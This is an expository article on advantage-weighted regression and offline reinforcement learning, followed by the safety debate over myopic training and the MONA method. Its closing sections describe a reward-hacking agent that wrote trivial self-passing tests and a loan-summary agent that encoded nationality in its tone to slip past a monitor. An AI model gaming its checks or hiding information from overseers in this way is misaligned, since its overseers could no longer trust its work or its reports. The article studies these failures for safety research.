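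As τ approaches 1, V(s) provably approaches the value of the best action that the behaviour policy might take, assuming later actions are chosen the same way. However, V is harder to fit when τ is very close to 1, so τ is tuned in practice.

Using two losses also keeps lucky outcomes from making an action look better than it is. In the earlier gamble, where the single action in s₁ gives a reward of 3 a quarter of the time, L_Q averages over the outcomes, so waiting has its true value of 0.675 for any τ. Applying the expectile directly to the observed rewards with τ = 0.9 would give s₁ a value of 2.25, and waiting would wrongly look better than taking.

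During or after this training, IQL fits an actor by weighted regression, as in AWR. Neither value loss contains the actor, so the critic would learn the same values without it. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) uses this separation to test different actors while leaving IQL's value training unchanged. This would not be possible with TD3+BC, another offline method, because its actor supplies actions for the critic's targets.

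One-step methods have the same separation, but their critic only evaluates the behaviour in the dataset. IQL's critic also estimates the return from better later choices, so the claim about the critic fits IQL best. The claim holds strictly only for a fixed dataset, because an actor that collects new data, as in the fine-tuning experiments of Kostrikov and colleagues, affects the critic through those data.

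| Method | Source of foresight in the weight | Later choices it values | How the actor affects the estimate | Probability of waiting in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted regression | Full observed returns | Recorded ones | Only by collecting data | 0.06 |
| AWR | Full returns or TD(λ) targets, minus a baseline | Recorded ones | Only by collecting data | 0.18 with full returns |
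| One-step methods | Critic of the behaviour policy | Recorded ones | Not at all | 0.11 |
| AWAC | Critic of the current actor | The actor's own | It supplies actions for the targets | 0.37 |
| IQL | Expectile critic | Close to the best recorded ones | Not at all on a fixed record | 0.26 with τ = 0.9 |

Q-value weighted regression, proposed by Kozakowski and colleagues, samples several actions from the recorded policy at the next state and combines their estimated values. Averaging these values evaluates the recorded policy, while taking their maximum approximates the value of the best available action. The default formula gives a result between the average and the maximum, much as the expectile does in IQL.

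### Combining parts of recorded trajectories

In the example, about 2% of recorded episodes follow the best plan from start to finish, but a record may contain none. Suppose every episode that waited in s₀ went on to pick the 0, while other episodes began in s₁ and picked the 3. No observed return would credit waiting, but a bootstrapped critic could, because it learns the value of s₁ from all the episodes that pass through it.

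Researchers call this stitching. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, list it among the main reasons to prefer offline reinforcement learning to plain imitation. In the example, bootstrapping connects the recorded fragments, but a critic that averages over the recorded choices in s₁ may still undervalue the path. The expectile helps reduce this undervaluation.

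AntMaze, a group of tasks in D4RL, tests this ability. A simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze, and the recordings for the medium and large mazes contain few or no good routes from start to goal. A score of 100 on one maze means that the robot always reaches the goal. These are the 2021 results from Kostrikov and colleagues:

| | IQL | One-step | AWAC | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
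| All six AntMaze tasks | 378.0 | 125.3 | 107.7 | 100.2 |
| The four medium and large mazes | 228.3 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Nine locomotion tasks | 692.4 | 684.6 | 450.7 | 466.7 |

The difference between IQL and the one-step method comes almost entirely from the mazes; the two are nearly equal on the locomotion tasks, where the data include many good trajectories. AWAC's critic can also, in principle, value better later choices, but AWAC did hardly better than imitation on AntMaze, so bootstrapping alone is not enough to do well there. The critic also has to be accurate, and the feedback described above may have made AWAC's estimates less accurate, although the benchmark scores alone cannot establish this.

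Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023) independently found a similar result in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, where they reimplemented eight methods in a single framework. Across the six mazes, IQL scored 384.0 and the one-step method scored 115.2. A tuned version of CRR, which like AWAC weights recorded actions exponentially by advantage, scored 41.9. But on tasks in a simulated kitchen, the one-step method scored 181.7 and IQL scored 153.4, so IQL's critic is not better for every kind of data.

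Kang and colleagues also found IQL sensitive to implementation details. On the locomotion tasks, a higher τ reduced its total score by 16.2%, and training the actor only after the critic had finished, instead of alongside it, reduced it by 16.3%. The actor cannot have changed the critic in either case. The second reduction may occur because an actor trained alongside the critic learns from a series of estimates, and so depends less on the errors of the final one.

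Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, question whether stitching requires temporal-difference learning. They point out that recorded trajectories in realistic tasks almost never pass through exactly the same state. A critic therefore has to generalise between similar states, however it computes its targets.

In one grid-world study, an agent carried boxes to target squares. In one test, the agent practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the board, then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. In another, it practised with some of the boxes already in place, then had to move them all. Monte Carlo critics achieved some stitching, and temporal-difference critics did only slightly better. Enlarging the critic's network made more difference than changing the type of training target. With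 several boxes, even temporal-difference critics could fail on the diagonal task.

The grid-world result means that a critic trained on complete returns may also recombine experience, so bootstrapping is not the only possible source of this ability. It does not overturn the AntMaze results, because the grid-world agents collected their own data and chose actions directly from the critic's values, without a separate actor. IQL's advantage on AntMaze is still good evidence that the choice of critic can determine whether weighted regression works at all on a fixed dataset.

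### Ordinary policy gradients have the same form

If an actor's loss looks short-sighted because each term concerns a single decision, the same is true of the most common alternative to weighted regression. Policy-gradient methods adjust the actor's parameters in the direction that increases the expected return J. The policy gradient theorem, which Sutton and colleagues published in 1999, gives that direction:

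∇J(θ) = E[Q^π(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a|s)]

Here the states and actions come from the current policy, and states carry the same discounted visit counts as in AWR's derivation. Each term covers a single decision, as in AWR's regression, and later consequences affect the term only through its weight. The formula contains no derivatives of later states or rewards, yet it gives the exact gradient of the long-term return.

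Subtracting V(s) from the weight turns it into the advantage. This leaves the average update unchanged because action probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes cancel. REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, uses observed returns instead of a critic's estimates, while actor-critic methods use a critic to reduce noise in the update. With either method, setting the discount factor to zero would make the training short-sighted without changing the form of the actor's update.

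When the temperature β is high, exp(A/β) is approximately 1 + A/β. The 1 contributes plain imitation to AWR's update, and A/β contributes the policy gradient, scaled down by β. If the data comes from the current actor, the imitation part averages to zero at the first step, so that step points in almost the same direction as the policy gradient.

AWR and a policy gradient differ more at lower temperatures. In the original take-or-wait task, a policy gradient would weight examples directly by their advantages, −0.34 for taking and +1.36 for waiting. An example of taking would make taking less likely, while an example of waiting would make waiting more likely and have four times the weight. AWR's exponential weights, 0.71 for taking and 3.90 for waiting, are both positive, so taking becomes less likely only because waiting gains more.

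Negative weights let a program learn directly from failures, but they are risky when the dataset is fixed. The weighted loss can keep falling as an action's probability approaches zero, without ever reaching a minimum. Fresh data limit this because actions the actor has stopped choosing no longer appear in the batch. PPO also limits how much its objective can gain from changing an action's probability in one batch. With discrete actions, AWR's loss is bounded below without either safeguard, and AWR can reuse data from old policies.

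*Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) compares both kinds of weight in a language model that suggests actions in text games. One version rescales advantages to non-negative weights, while the other uses the advantages themselves, so training on a bad action makes the model less likely to suggest it again. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) selects training episodes by the absolute size of their advantage, so a severe failure is as likely to enter the batch as an equally large success. AWR would give that failure very little weight.

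None of these differences concerns how far ahead the method accounts for rewards. REINFORCE and PPO also train the actor with a one-decision loss, so if that loss were enough to make AWR's actor myopic, their actors would be myopic too.

### Language models and robots

Reinforcement learning for language models often works without a critic. A common method, GRPO, generates several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. If one of four responses is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct response then gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ 1.7, and the others each get about −0.6.

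Every token in a response then receives that response's advantage. The first token can get credit for an answer that comes thousands of tokens later, without bootstrapping. This credit is crude, though, because a decisive reasoning step and an irrelevant remark in the same response get the same weight. Training can distinguish them only by comparing many responses.

*Self-Credit* (2026) refines this for language-model agents that search for information over many turns. It multiplies the whole-response advantage by a separate weight for each turn, based on which turns the model cites as useful. In successful attempts, summaries and final answers receive credit automatically. All the tokens within a turn still share one weight. Because the actor produces the citations, it has some influence over how its training distributes credit.

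*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, another recent paper, trains its question-asking model with AWR's exponential weights and GRPO-style advantages, which compare alternative responses at the same point in a conversation. The responses are fixed in advance, so the training needs no correction for data from an older policy. The group average replaces AWR's baseline without a separate value network, and any foresight must come from how the turn reward scores a question.

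*HarnessMDP* (2026) applies exponential weights to whole trajectories. It trains a controller for a harness, the software that manages how a language-model agent works through a task. There are no rewards for individual actions. For any measurable habit Ψ, such as how often the agent checks its work, weighting the trajectories changes its average by

Cov(w, Ψ) / E[w]

where w is a trajectory's weight and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the habit is more common in highly weighted trajectories. Such habits gain weight even though nothing rewarded them directly. The formula measures association, however, so a useless habit that often accompanies success gains weight too.

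*SRPO* (2025) combines AWR with a measure of task progress to train robots that act on images and instructions. Its real-world experiments used only recorded data because exploration could be unsafe and resetting the equipment by hand took too long. The resulting policies outperformed supervised fine-tuning on all five manipulation tasks.

A more elaborate system won the simulation round of the LeHome Challenge 2026, a competition in which two robot arms fold clothes. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) reports a success rate of 79.63%, 6.1 percentage points ahead of the runner-up among 62 teams. The system samples recorded moments with probability proportional to exp(A), with A clipped to between −2 and 2, instead of multiplying the loss by a weight. Moments with the highest A are therefore about 55 times as likely to be sampled as those with the lowest.

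Larchenko preferred this approach to PPO partly because valid movements are a tiny fraction of the network's possible outputs. Pushing the policy away from a bad movement would probably lead to another invalid one, while reweighting moves it towards movements that already work. The drawback is that the robot discovers few new behaviours. Larchenko calls the preference a subjective bet. The competition entry had few controlled comparisons, so its result cannot show how much the advantage weighting contributed.

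A single network serves as both actor and critic, choosing the robot's actions and predicting whether the fold will succeed. Its predictions help to calculate the advantages, which in turn determine what it is trained to do. The action and value outputs also share internal layers, so training one can change the other, whereas IQL keeps the actor and critic separate.

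## The view that the label says nothing about safety

REINFORCE, PPO and AWR all train the actor one decision at a time, with weights that reflect future rewards. Ngo argued in 2020 that calling training myopic tells us little about how dangerous the resulting agent will be, because training an agent to do well at long tasks requires scoring each step by its long-run value.

Suppose one agent gets a reward for each berry it collects, while another gets approval for each action that its supervisor expects to lead to berries. The first agent learns to acquire tools and land because they help it collect more berries. The second learns to do the same because a competent supervisor can foresee that benefit and will approve. If the first agent goes too far in acquiring resources, Ngo sees no reason to expect the second to behave better.

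### Identical training under two descriptions

The optimal action value Q\*(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts optimally. In the original take-or-wait task, with a discount factor of 0.9, it is 1 for taking and 2.7 for waiting.

Ngo compares an agent that learns from a reward R in the ordinary way with one that has a discount factor of zero and receives Q\* as its immediate reward. To find actions with a high Q\*, the myopically trained agent has to work out which actions lead to high rewards later, just as the ordinary agent does. If planning ahead helps with this, it helps both agents, so myopic training gives us no particular reason to expect myopic cognition.

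The match is even closer for AWR. Suppose waiting in the take-or-wait task gives a reward of 2.7 immediately, and the discount factor is 0. The same record then produces the same advantages and weights as the delayed reward with a discount factor of 0.9, so the fitted actor again waits 58% of the time.

Given the same random samples, every gradient step in s₀ would also be the same, because the weight is the only information about the future in the actor's update. By Ngo's definition, only one of these actors was trained myopically, but both make the same choice with the same probability.

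### Turning any score into a reward

Ngo also argued in the other direction. Let M(s, a) be any bounded score for single actions, such as a supervisor's approval. For any discount factor γ below 1, define a reward

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ E[max M(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and counts as 0 if the episode has ended. M is then the optimal action value for R. (Ngo's version leaves out the average E and lets the reward depend on the state that actually follows, which gives the same action values.)

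To prove this, move the last term to the other side:

M(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max M(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman optimality equation, in which the value of an action is its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Q\* satisfies the same equation, so we only need to show that the equation has a single solution. Let D be the largest difference between M and Q\* for any state and action. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels R. The best next values differ by at most D, so M and Q\* differ by at most γD. So D ≤ γD, and since γ is less than 1, D must be 0.

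In the take-or-wait task, the scores are 1 for taking, 2.7 for waiting and 3 for the only action in s₁. With γ = 0.9, the formula recovers the original rewards, which are 1 for taking, 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0 for waiting, and 3 in s₁.

Other discount factors give different rewards but the same action values:

| Discount factor | Reward for waiting | Reward in s₁ | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 3 | 2.7 |
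| 0.5 | 1.2 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 2.7 | 3 | 2.7 |

An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) states a general result of this kind. For any reward and any two discount factors strictly between 0 and 1, there is a second reward whose optimal policies and optimal state values at the second discount factor match those of the first reward at the first discount factor. Ngo's myopic agent corresponds to the last row of the table, where the discount factor reaches 0 and the score contains all the foresight.

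*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) already contained a proof that rewards and optimal action values correspond one to one. *From r to Q\** (2024) contains a version for language models that treats each token as an action. In that setting, the next state is the text so far plus the new token, so the proof can work backwards from the end of the text without averaging over next states.

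The correspondence is no longer one to one if the reward can depend on the next state. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Adding 1 to the reward for reaching one state and subtracting 1 for the other leaves every action value unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls this S′-redistribution. This non-uniqueness does not affect Ngo's argument, which requires only that one suitable reward exists.

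### Scores that wait for the outcome

Ngo's main practical complaint about myopic training is that the supervisor must predict so much. To train AlphaGo to play Go at a superhuman level, its developers needed only a rule for deciding who had won. Scoring each move in advance would have required a supervisor who already understood the moves, and Ngo thinks this would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

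A supervisor could avoid some of this difficulty by waiting. Suppose an agent sends an email. Under myopic training, the supervisor has to judge the email straight away. Under ordinary training, the supervisor can give no reward for the email and a high reward when a good reply arrives, and the learning algorithm passes credit back to the email. Ngo's third option, semi-myopic training, is to wait for the reply and then score the email itself. The agent still maximises only the score for the current step, but that score depends on what happened after the email was sent.

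AWR with full returns closely matches this description, because each decision's weight depends on the return that followed it. Methods with a bootstrapped critic, such as IQL, match it less directly, because they score a decision without using the rest of that episode. But the critic's estimate comes from the rewards that followed similar decisions elsewhere in the record, so observed outcomes still determine the score. A supervisor who forecasts an action's usefulness without using its outcome provides a different kind of signal.

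Semi-myopic training makes the supervisor's job easier, but Ngo admits that it leaves more room for manipulation. Suppose a series of actions misleads the supervisor into thinking that the final state is excellent. A supervisor who reviews the whole episode before scoring will approve of every action in the series, and training will reinforce them all. Ordinary training would also reinforce them all if the episode ended with a high reward. The only difference is that the supervisor, rather than the learning algorithm, assigns the credit. AWR assigns credit through the returns and the critic.

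*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) in effect tested such a signal. An agent summarised loan applications for a second model, which decided whether to grant the loan, and the summary was not supposed to reveal the applicant's nationality. The agent optimised only the score for its summary, but that score came from letting the second model finish the task and checking its decision. The agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, even though it optimised one step at a time. By design, nationality always predicted the correct decision in this task, which made the strategy unusually effective.

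Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, concluded from the discussion of Ngo's argument that superficial features of training, such as whether it adds up several rewards, are a poor basis for calling it myopic. He saw "no significant difference" between ordinary Q-learning and training a system to imitate Q-learning one step at a time. The latter closely resembles AWR, whose actor imitates recorded actions in proportions that depend on their long-run value. Hubinger accepted the point about training but replied that an agent whose own reasoning is myopic could still differ from one that plans.

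### When the discount factor makes no difference

In the take-or-wait task with its original rewards, changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0 reverses the best choice. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, identify a reward for which no such change can matter. The reward is the optimal advantage:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

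Here V\*(s) is the value of the best action in state s, so the best action has an optimal advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative one.

Suppose an agent receives A\* as its reward. It can never receive a positive reward, but it can always receive 0 by choosing the best action, so the highest possible return from any state is 0. The value of an action under the new reward is then

A\*(s, a) + γ′ × 0 = A\*(s, a)

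where γ′ is the discount factor in the new training. Because γ′ multiplies zero, the optimal policies are the same whatever its value, and they are also the optimal policies for the original reward.

In the take-or-wait task, the optimal advantage is 1 − 2.7 = −1.7 for taking, and 0 for waiting and for the action in s₁. With these advantages as rewards, an agent that looks only at the immediate reward waits, because 0 is greater than −1.7. An agent that looks far ahead also waits, because waiting leads only to another 0. The original discount factor of 0.9 still matters, because it was used to calculate the advantages.

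The usual method for training programs on human preferences shows people pairs of short behaviour segments and assumes that they prefer the one with more reward. Knox and colleagues argue that people tend to prefer the segment whose decisions are closer to the best possible ones. If so, what developers call a reward model actually estimates the optimal advantage.

This would explain why developers could successfully train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 as if nothing came after each response, which amounts to a discount factor of 0, even though conversations have many turns. If the people comparing responses already considered where each one would lead the conversation, ignoring later turns did no harm. Such training would be myopic in form but would still reward foresight. Knox and colleagues do not claim that human preferences always work this way, and the chatbots' success does not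 show whether the preferences used to train them did.

Their result also depends on having the exact advantage. A learned estimate may not have a maximum of 0 in every state. Without discounting, an agent that can collect a small positive error each time it goes round a loop will prefer looping forever to finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will prefer to finish even when finishing is a mistake. Over 1,080 training runs, the sign of the best loop's total predicted well whether treating the estimate as a reward did better or worse than choosing the action with the highest estimate. Shifting the estimates so that the maximum in each state was 0 removed the difference in all 90 small test tasks.

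### Being optimal for some reward

Alex Turner objected that Ngo's construction would support an absurd conclusion. Suppose we give every action in every state a random score between 0 and 1, and the agent always picks the action with the highest score. Ngo's formula turns these scores into a reward for which the agent's behaviour is optimal. Turner holds that most reward functions favour seeking power, meaning the ability to reach many different outcomes. Applying that claim to this reward would suggest that the agent probably seeks power, even though its preferences are random.

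Turner argues that every policy is optimal for some reward, yet most policies do not seek power. To show that approval leads to dangerous behaviour, we would need to know something about how the supervisor calculates approval.

Suppose the score in the take-or-wait task is just the immediate reward, which is 1 for taking, 0 for waiting and 3 in s₁. The agent then ignores the future and always takes. With γ = 0.9, Ngo's formula gives waiting a reward of 0 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.7, which exactly cancels the discounted reward from s₁. The short-sighted agent's behavior is therefore also optimal for an odd but far-sighted reward. Because the construction works both for scores that ignore the future and for scores that account for it, it cannot show that the two carry the same risks.

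Turner also noted that the construction can fail if the reward must depend only on outcomes. Two actions that lead to the same state then have to get the same reward, even though a supervisor may approve of one and not the other.

Ngo's best answer, which does not rely on the construction, is that it doesn't help for most scoring rules to be harmless if the harmless ones cannot train the capable agents people want. He argues that a useful score has to reflect which actions lead to valuable states, so it will favour gaining power wherever power helps to reach them. No theorem about arbitrary scores can establish this, because it is a claim about useful supervision. Rohin Shah, whose defence of approval started from the same exchange, disputed that a supervisor's judgement has to work this way.

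Turner's objection is much weaker against an advantage-weighted actor whose weights come from a reward. The designer chose the reward and the program calculated the weights from it, so nobody has to invent a reward afterwards to explain the scores. Ngo's original comparison between R and its optimal action values is then enough. The objection would matter again if the weights came directly from a person's opinion of each action.

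### Which reward the weights represent

There is a gap between Ngo's comparison and AWR, however, because AWR's weights do not normally come from Q\*. They come from Q^μ, which assumes that the recorded policy makes all the later choices. If we put Q^μ into Ngo's formula in place of M, we get

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − γ E[max A^μ(s′, a′)]

An actor that always chose the action with the highest Q^μ would be optimal for a modified reward that subtracts a penalty for entering any state in which the recorded policy could have done better. This is because Q^μ(s, a) equals R(s, a) + γ E[V^μ(s′)], and the best action value in s′ exceeds V^μ(s′) by the largest advantage available there.

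The penalty is large in the version of take-or-wait where s₁ offers a choice between 3 and 0 and the recorded policy picks the 3 only 10% of the time. The value of s₁ is 0.3, so picking the 3 has an advantage of 2.7, and the penalty for waiting is 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43. With a more optimistic critic, the penalty is smaller:

| Critic | Value of s₁ | Score for waiting | Reward for waiting that would make this score optimal |
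|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 0.30 | 0.27 | −2.43 |
| IQL, τ = 0.9 | 1.50 | 1.35 | −1.35 |
| AWAC | 2.07 | 1.86 | −0.84 |
| IQL, τ = 0.99 | 2.75 | 2.48 | −0.22 |
| Optimal | 3.00 | 2.70 | 0 |

The designer's actual reward for waiting is 0. Taking is worth 1, so a penalty above 1.7 makes waiting look worse than taking. Only the one-step critic reaches that level.

Suppose that waiting and then picking the 3 stands for an undesired strategy that exploits a flaw in the reward. Ordinary training to the optimum would find this strategy, while an actor trained with the one-step critic would learn to avoid its first move. But the actor would also avoid that move if the strategy were harmless and useful, because the critic undervalues the plan only when the recorded policy rarely completes it. If the record were full of completed attempts, the actor would no longer learn to avoid the undesired strategy.

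The gap closes as the critic approaches the optimum. When AWR collects fresh data and its policy improves, the largest remaining advantages shrink towards 0, and the penalties shrink with them. On a fixed dataset, IQL's critic gets close to the optimum if τ is near 1, at least for the actions in that dataset. Once the critic is near the optimum, Ngo's comparison applies to the reward that the designer wrote.

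Knox and colleagues' result holds only with an optimal critic, for the same reason. In the modified task, the recorded policy's advantages are about +0.15 for taking, −0.58 for waiting and +2.7 for picking the 3. If we use these as rewards with a discount factor of 0, taking is better. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth −0.58 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 1.85, so waiting is better. A second discount factor would therefore still matter for AWR's ordinary advantages.

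### The same optimum, reached differently

Even with the right reward, Ngo's equivalence concerns optimal behaviour, which finite training may not reach. Ngo expected a myopic learner trained on approval scores to do better than an ordinary learner trained on an equivalent reward converted from those scores. The conversion removes the credit assignment from the scores, so the ordinary learner has to work it out again.

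The Risky Corridor shows how large the difference can be. Going left is worth 80 if the agent then makes the right choice, while going right is worth 4. If we give the actor these optimal values as immediate scores and start from random behaviour with β = 20, one fit raises the probability of going left from 50% to about 98%. Ordinary AWR, which evaluates the random policy first, lowers it to about 33%, and fresh data then raise it to 96%. If training stopped after one round, the two actors would favour opposite directions.

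Knox and colleagues found a similar difference in speed in 100 small grid worlds. Q-learning needed less experience when the reward was the optimal advantage than when it was the original reward. Choosing the action with the highest learned advantage, with no further reinforcement learning, worked even better.

Optimal policies can also change abruptly where a trained actor would not. In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) proves that when two actions are equally good, a tiny change in the reward can completely change the optimal policy. In the original take-or-wait task with γ = ⅓, both actions are worth 1. Raising the reward in s₁ from 3 to 3.03 makes waiting worth 1.01, so the optimal policy always waits. But one round of AWR with β = 1 raises the probability of waiting only from 20% to about 20.2%. Xu shows that a bonus for randomness smooths such jumps, and AWR's penalty for moving away from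 the data has a similar effect.

This objection does not distinguish between two advantage-weighted actors that receive the same weights for the same data, because they have the same training and the same optimum. It applies when one learner receives accurate long-run scores and the other has to estimate them from rewards. That is a reason to look at how the critic is trained, but we still learn nothing from the shape of the actor's loss.

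Ngo also limits the equivalence to training that the agent cannot influence, since an agent that can raise its own later rewards may gain from doing so under ordinary training but not under myopic training. AWR is ordinary training in this sense, because higher rewards later in an episode increase the weights on earlier actions.

Demski suggested a different test for myopic training, that small errors in the training signal should be unlikely to cause huge errors in the outcome. He was not sure how to turn this into a definition, but a bound that Xu uses suggests how it might apply to AWR. If two rewards never differ by more than ε, their optimal action values differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 that the agent can collect at every step can therefore change an action's value by as much as 1. At AWR's usual temperature of 0.05, an advantage of 1 is far more than the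 weights need to reach their cap.

Converting scores to rewards magnifies errors much less than converting rewards to scores. Changing every score M by at most ε changes the reward in Ngo's formula by at most (1 + γ)ε, which is less than 2ε. Unlike a small error in a supervisor's score, a small error in a reward can build up over many steps before it reaches the actor's weight. By Demski's test, an advantage-weighted actor with a discount factor close to 1 was not trained myopically, even though its loss handles one decision at a time.

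## The view that safety depends on where the foresight comes from

Rohin Shah defended approval on the basis of how errors build up. People rarely have a correct reward, and Shah argued that a small mistake in a reward can make a catastrophe the best available outcome, while a small mistake in someone's approval of single actions probably will not. He accepted much of Ngo's argument, including that people who could give perfect approval could also supply a perfect reward, and that asking for approval is a handicap if they already have a correct reward. He also agreed that myopic training is not particularly likely to produce myopic cognition.

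His example is a boat-racing game in which the trained program drove in circles instead of finishing the race. Suppose finishing is worth 5, and a badly chosen bonus adds 0.1 for every step spent circling. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling for ever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, so an agent that maximises its return never finishes. Suppose instead that a supervisor scores each turn of the wheel separately and overrates circling by the same 0.1. The agent still heads for the finish, unless without that error the supervisor would have scored turning towards the finish and turning to circle almost equally.

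Nobody can wait a hundred years to find out whether an action was good, so its long-term effects have to be predicted. In ordinary training, the learning algorithm makes the prediction, and it predicts the reward as written, including any flaws. Shah would rather have people predict the effects, perhaps with the agent's help, because nobody yet knows how to ensure that an agent selects actions by what people think is good.

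Ngo replied, as with the berries, that useful approval also has to come from predicted outcomes, so any mistake in the supervisor's idea of a good outcome affects the approval. Ngo also doubted that such errors stay small, because one small flaw in how a supervisor thinks can shift many scores in the same direction.

Turner sided with Shah on this point. He compared an agent that maximises a reward for "Turner has a fun day" with one that maximises his approval of actions he expects to lead to a fun adventure. The first might take over the world to secure its reward. The second could do so only if a long series of separate approvals all favoured the dangerous plan. Ngo answered that the approvals are not really separate, since each depends on the same forecast of a fun adventure.

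The disagreement depended on whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought they usually do, through habits and rules of thumb. For instance, most people reject killing one person to give organs to five others, and he doubted that they reach that judgment by predicting outcomes. He conceded that a supervisor less capable than the agent would probably have to judge by consequences. But he hoped supervisors would have help that made them more capable than the agent. In debate, for example, two agents argue in front of a judge, so the judge and one agent together oversee the other.

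### Short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted scores

Five years later, Farquhar and colleagues, with Shah as senior author, turned this position into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA. They designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. They were concerned with strategies that people cannot recognise as bad, so the method must work even if the overseer never detects the hack.

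A MONA agent chooses the action that maximises

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the non-myopic approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards do not appear, so this is training with a discount factor of zero. All the foresight has to come from r^A.

In the sourdough example, feeding the starter has an immediate reward of −1. An overseer who knows about bread expects a loaf worth 10 two steps later and gives approval of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, for a total of 7.1. Going to bed has an immediate reward of 0 and gets approval of 1.62. These totals equal the returns, but the overseer used knowledge of baking to supply the approval before anyone had seen a loaf. If the overseer thought starters needed no feeding, both actions would get the same approval and the agent would go to bed.

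Approval can come from hand-written rules, a model of human preferences, a prediction market or even a research project, as long as it does not depend on what the agent's action led to. This condition rules out semi-myopic training, although in 2020 Shah was willing to let a supervisor watch a whole episode before scoring its actions.

Two results in an appendix bring the method very close to AWR. The first, which is consistent with Ngo's comparison, is that a myopic learner given exact long-run scores finds the best policy for the original task. The second is that if r^A is the expected later return under some expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. In that case, the sum r^I + r^A is the expert's action value Q(s, a), and AWR's weights depend on the same quantity for the recorded policy, Q^μ(s, a). A MONA agent and an AWR actor could therefore learn from identical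 numbers. On Shah's view, their safety would still depend on whether the numbers came from someone's judgement or from observed returns.

### What the agent has a reason to control

Farquhar and colleagues state the benefit of MONA as a theorem about a causal influence diagram, a drawing with an arrow from each event to the events it directly affects. An agent has a control incentive over an event if a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that event, to the score the agent is trying to maximise.

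Under ordinary training, feeding the starter affects the morning, the morning affects the loaf, and the loaf's reward counts towards the evening's score. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, feeding still affects the loaf, but the loaf does not affect the evening's score. By Theorem 3.1, a MONA agent has a control incentive over the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval, but not over anything later.

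The agent still optimizes for the overseer's approval, so it can gain by making an action look more promising than it is. But it gains nothing from using one action to set up undeserved approval for a later one.

The rule against observed outcomes keeps the diagram free of an arrow from the loaf to the score. If the overseer waited for the loaf before scoring the evening, that arrow would appear, and the incentive to control the loaf would come back. AWR with full returns has this arrow, because the program calculates the weight from a return that includes later rewards.

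### Two tasks for a language model

Two of the three experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, in two-step episodes. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary training passed the second step's reward back to the first step.

In the programming task, the agent wrote ten test cases for a problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the problem. The code's reward was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers checked whether the code worked using separate tests that played no part in training. They ran each method with ten random seeds.

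After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less reward during training, but its code did better on the separate tests.

The untrained model already solved most of the problems. To leave room for improvement through training, the experiment artificially lowered its starting performance with a prompt that described it as a bad programmer and instructed it to write incorrect solutions.

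It is also less clear than it seems why MONA worked here. In a 2025 interview with MONA co-author David Lindner, the podcast host Daniel Filan pointed out that a trivial test is still correct, so it should score as well as a thorough one. Nothing would then steer a MONA agent away from trivial tests. Lindner answered that nothing would steer it towards them either. He also suspected that the scoring model gave slightly higher scores to thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA may therefore have depended partly on a scorer that could roughly recognise a good test, which Lindner considers a fair imitation of a human overseer.

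The loan task has a clearer design. The agent had to summarise an application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any summary that alluded to nationality. The researchers generated the data so that nationality always matched the correct decision, while cash flow matched it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

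Over five seeds, ordinary training exceeded this ceiling and MONA settled close to it. The monitor penalised almost nothing in either case. But changing only the nationality in an application made the ordinary agent's score fall sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly moved. The ordinary agent had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for English applicants than for Welsh ones.

The monitor contributed little. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of its penalty, so the agent earned a bonus for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone, probably because the untrained model was already reluctant to mention nationality. The difference between the two agents came from whether the reward for the decision reached the summary.

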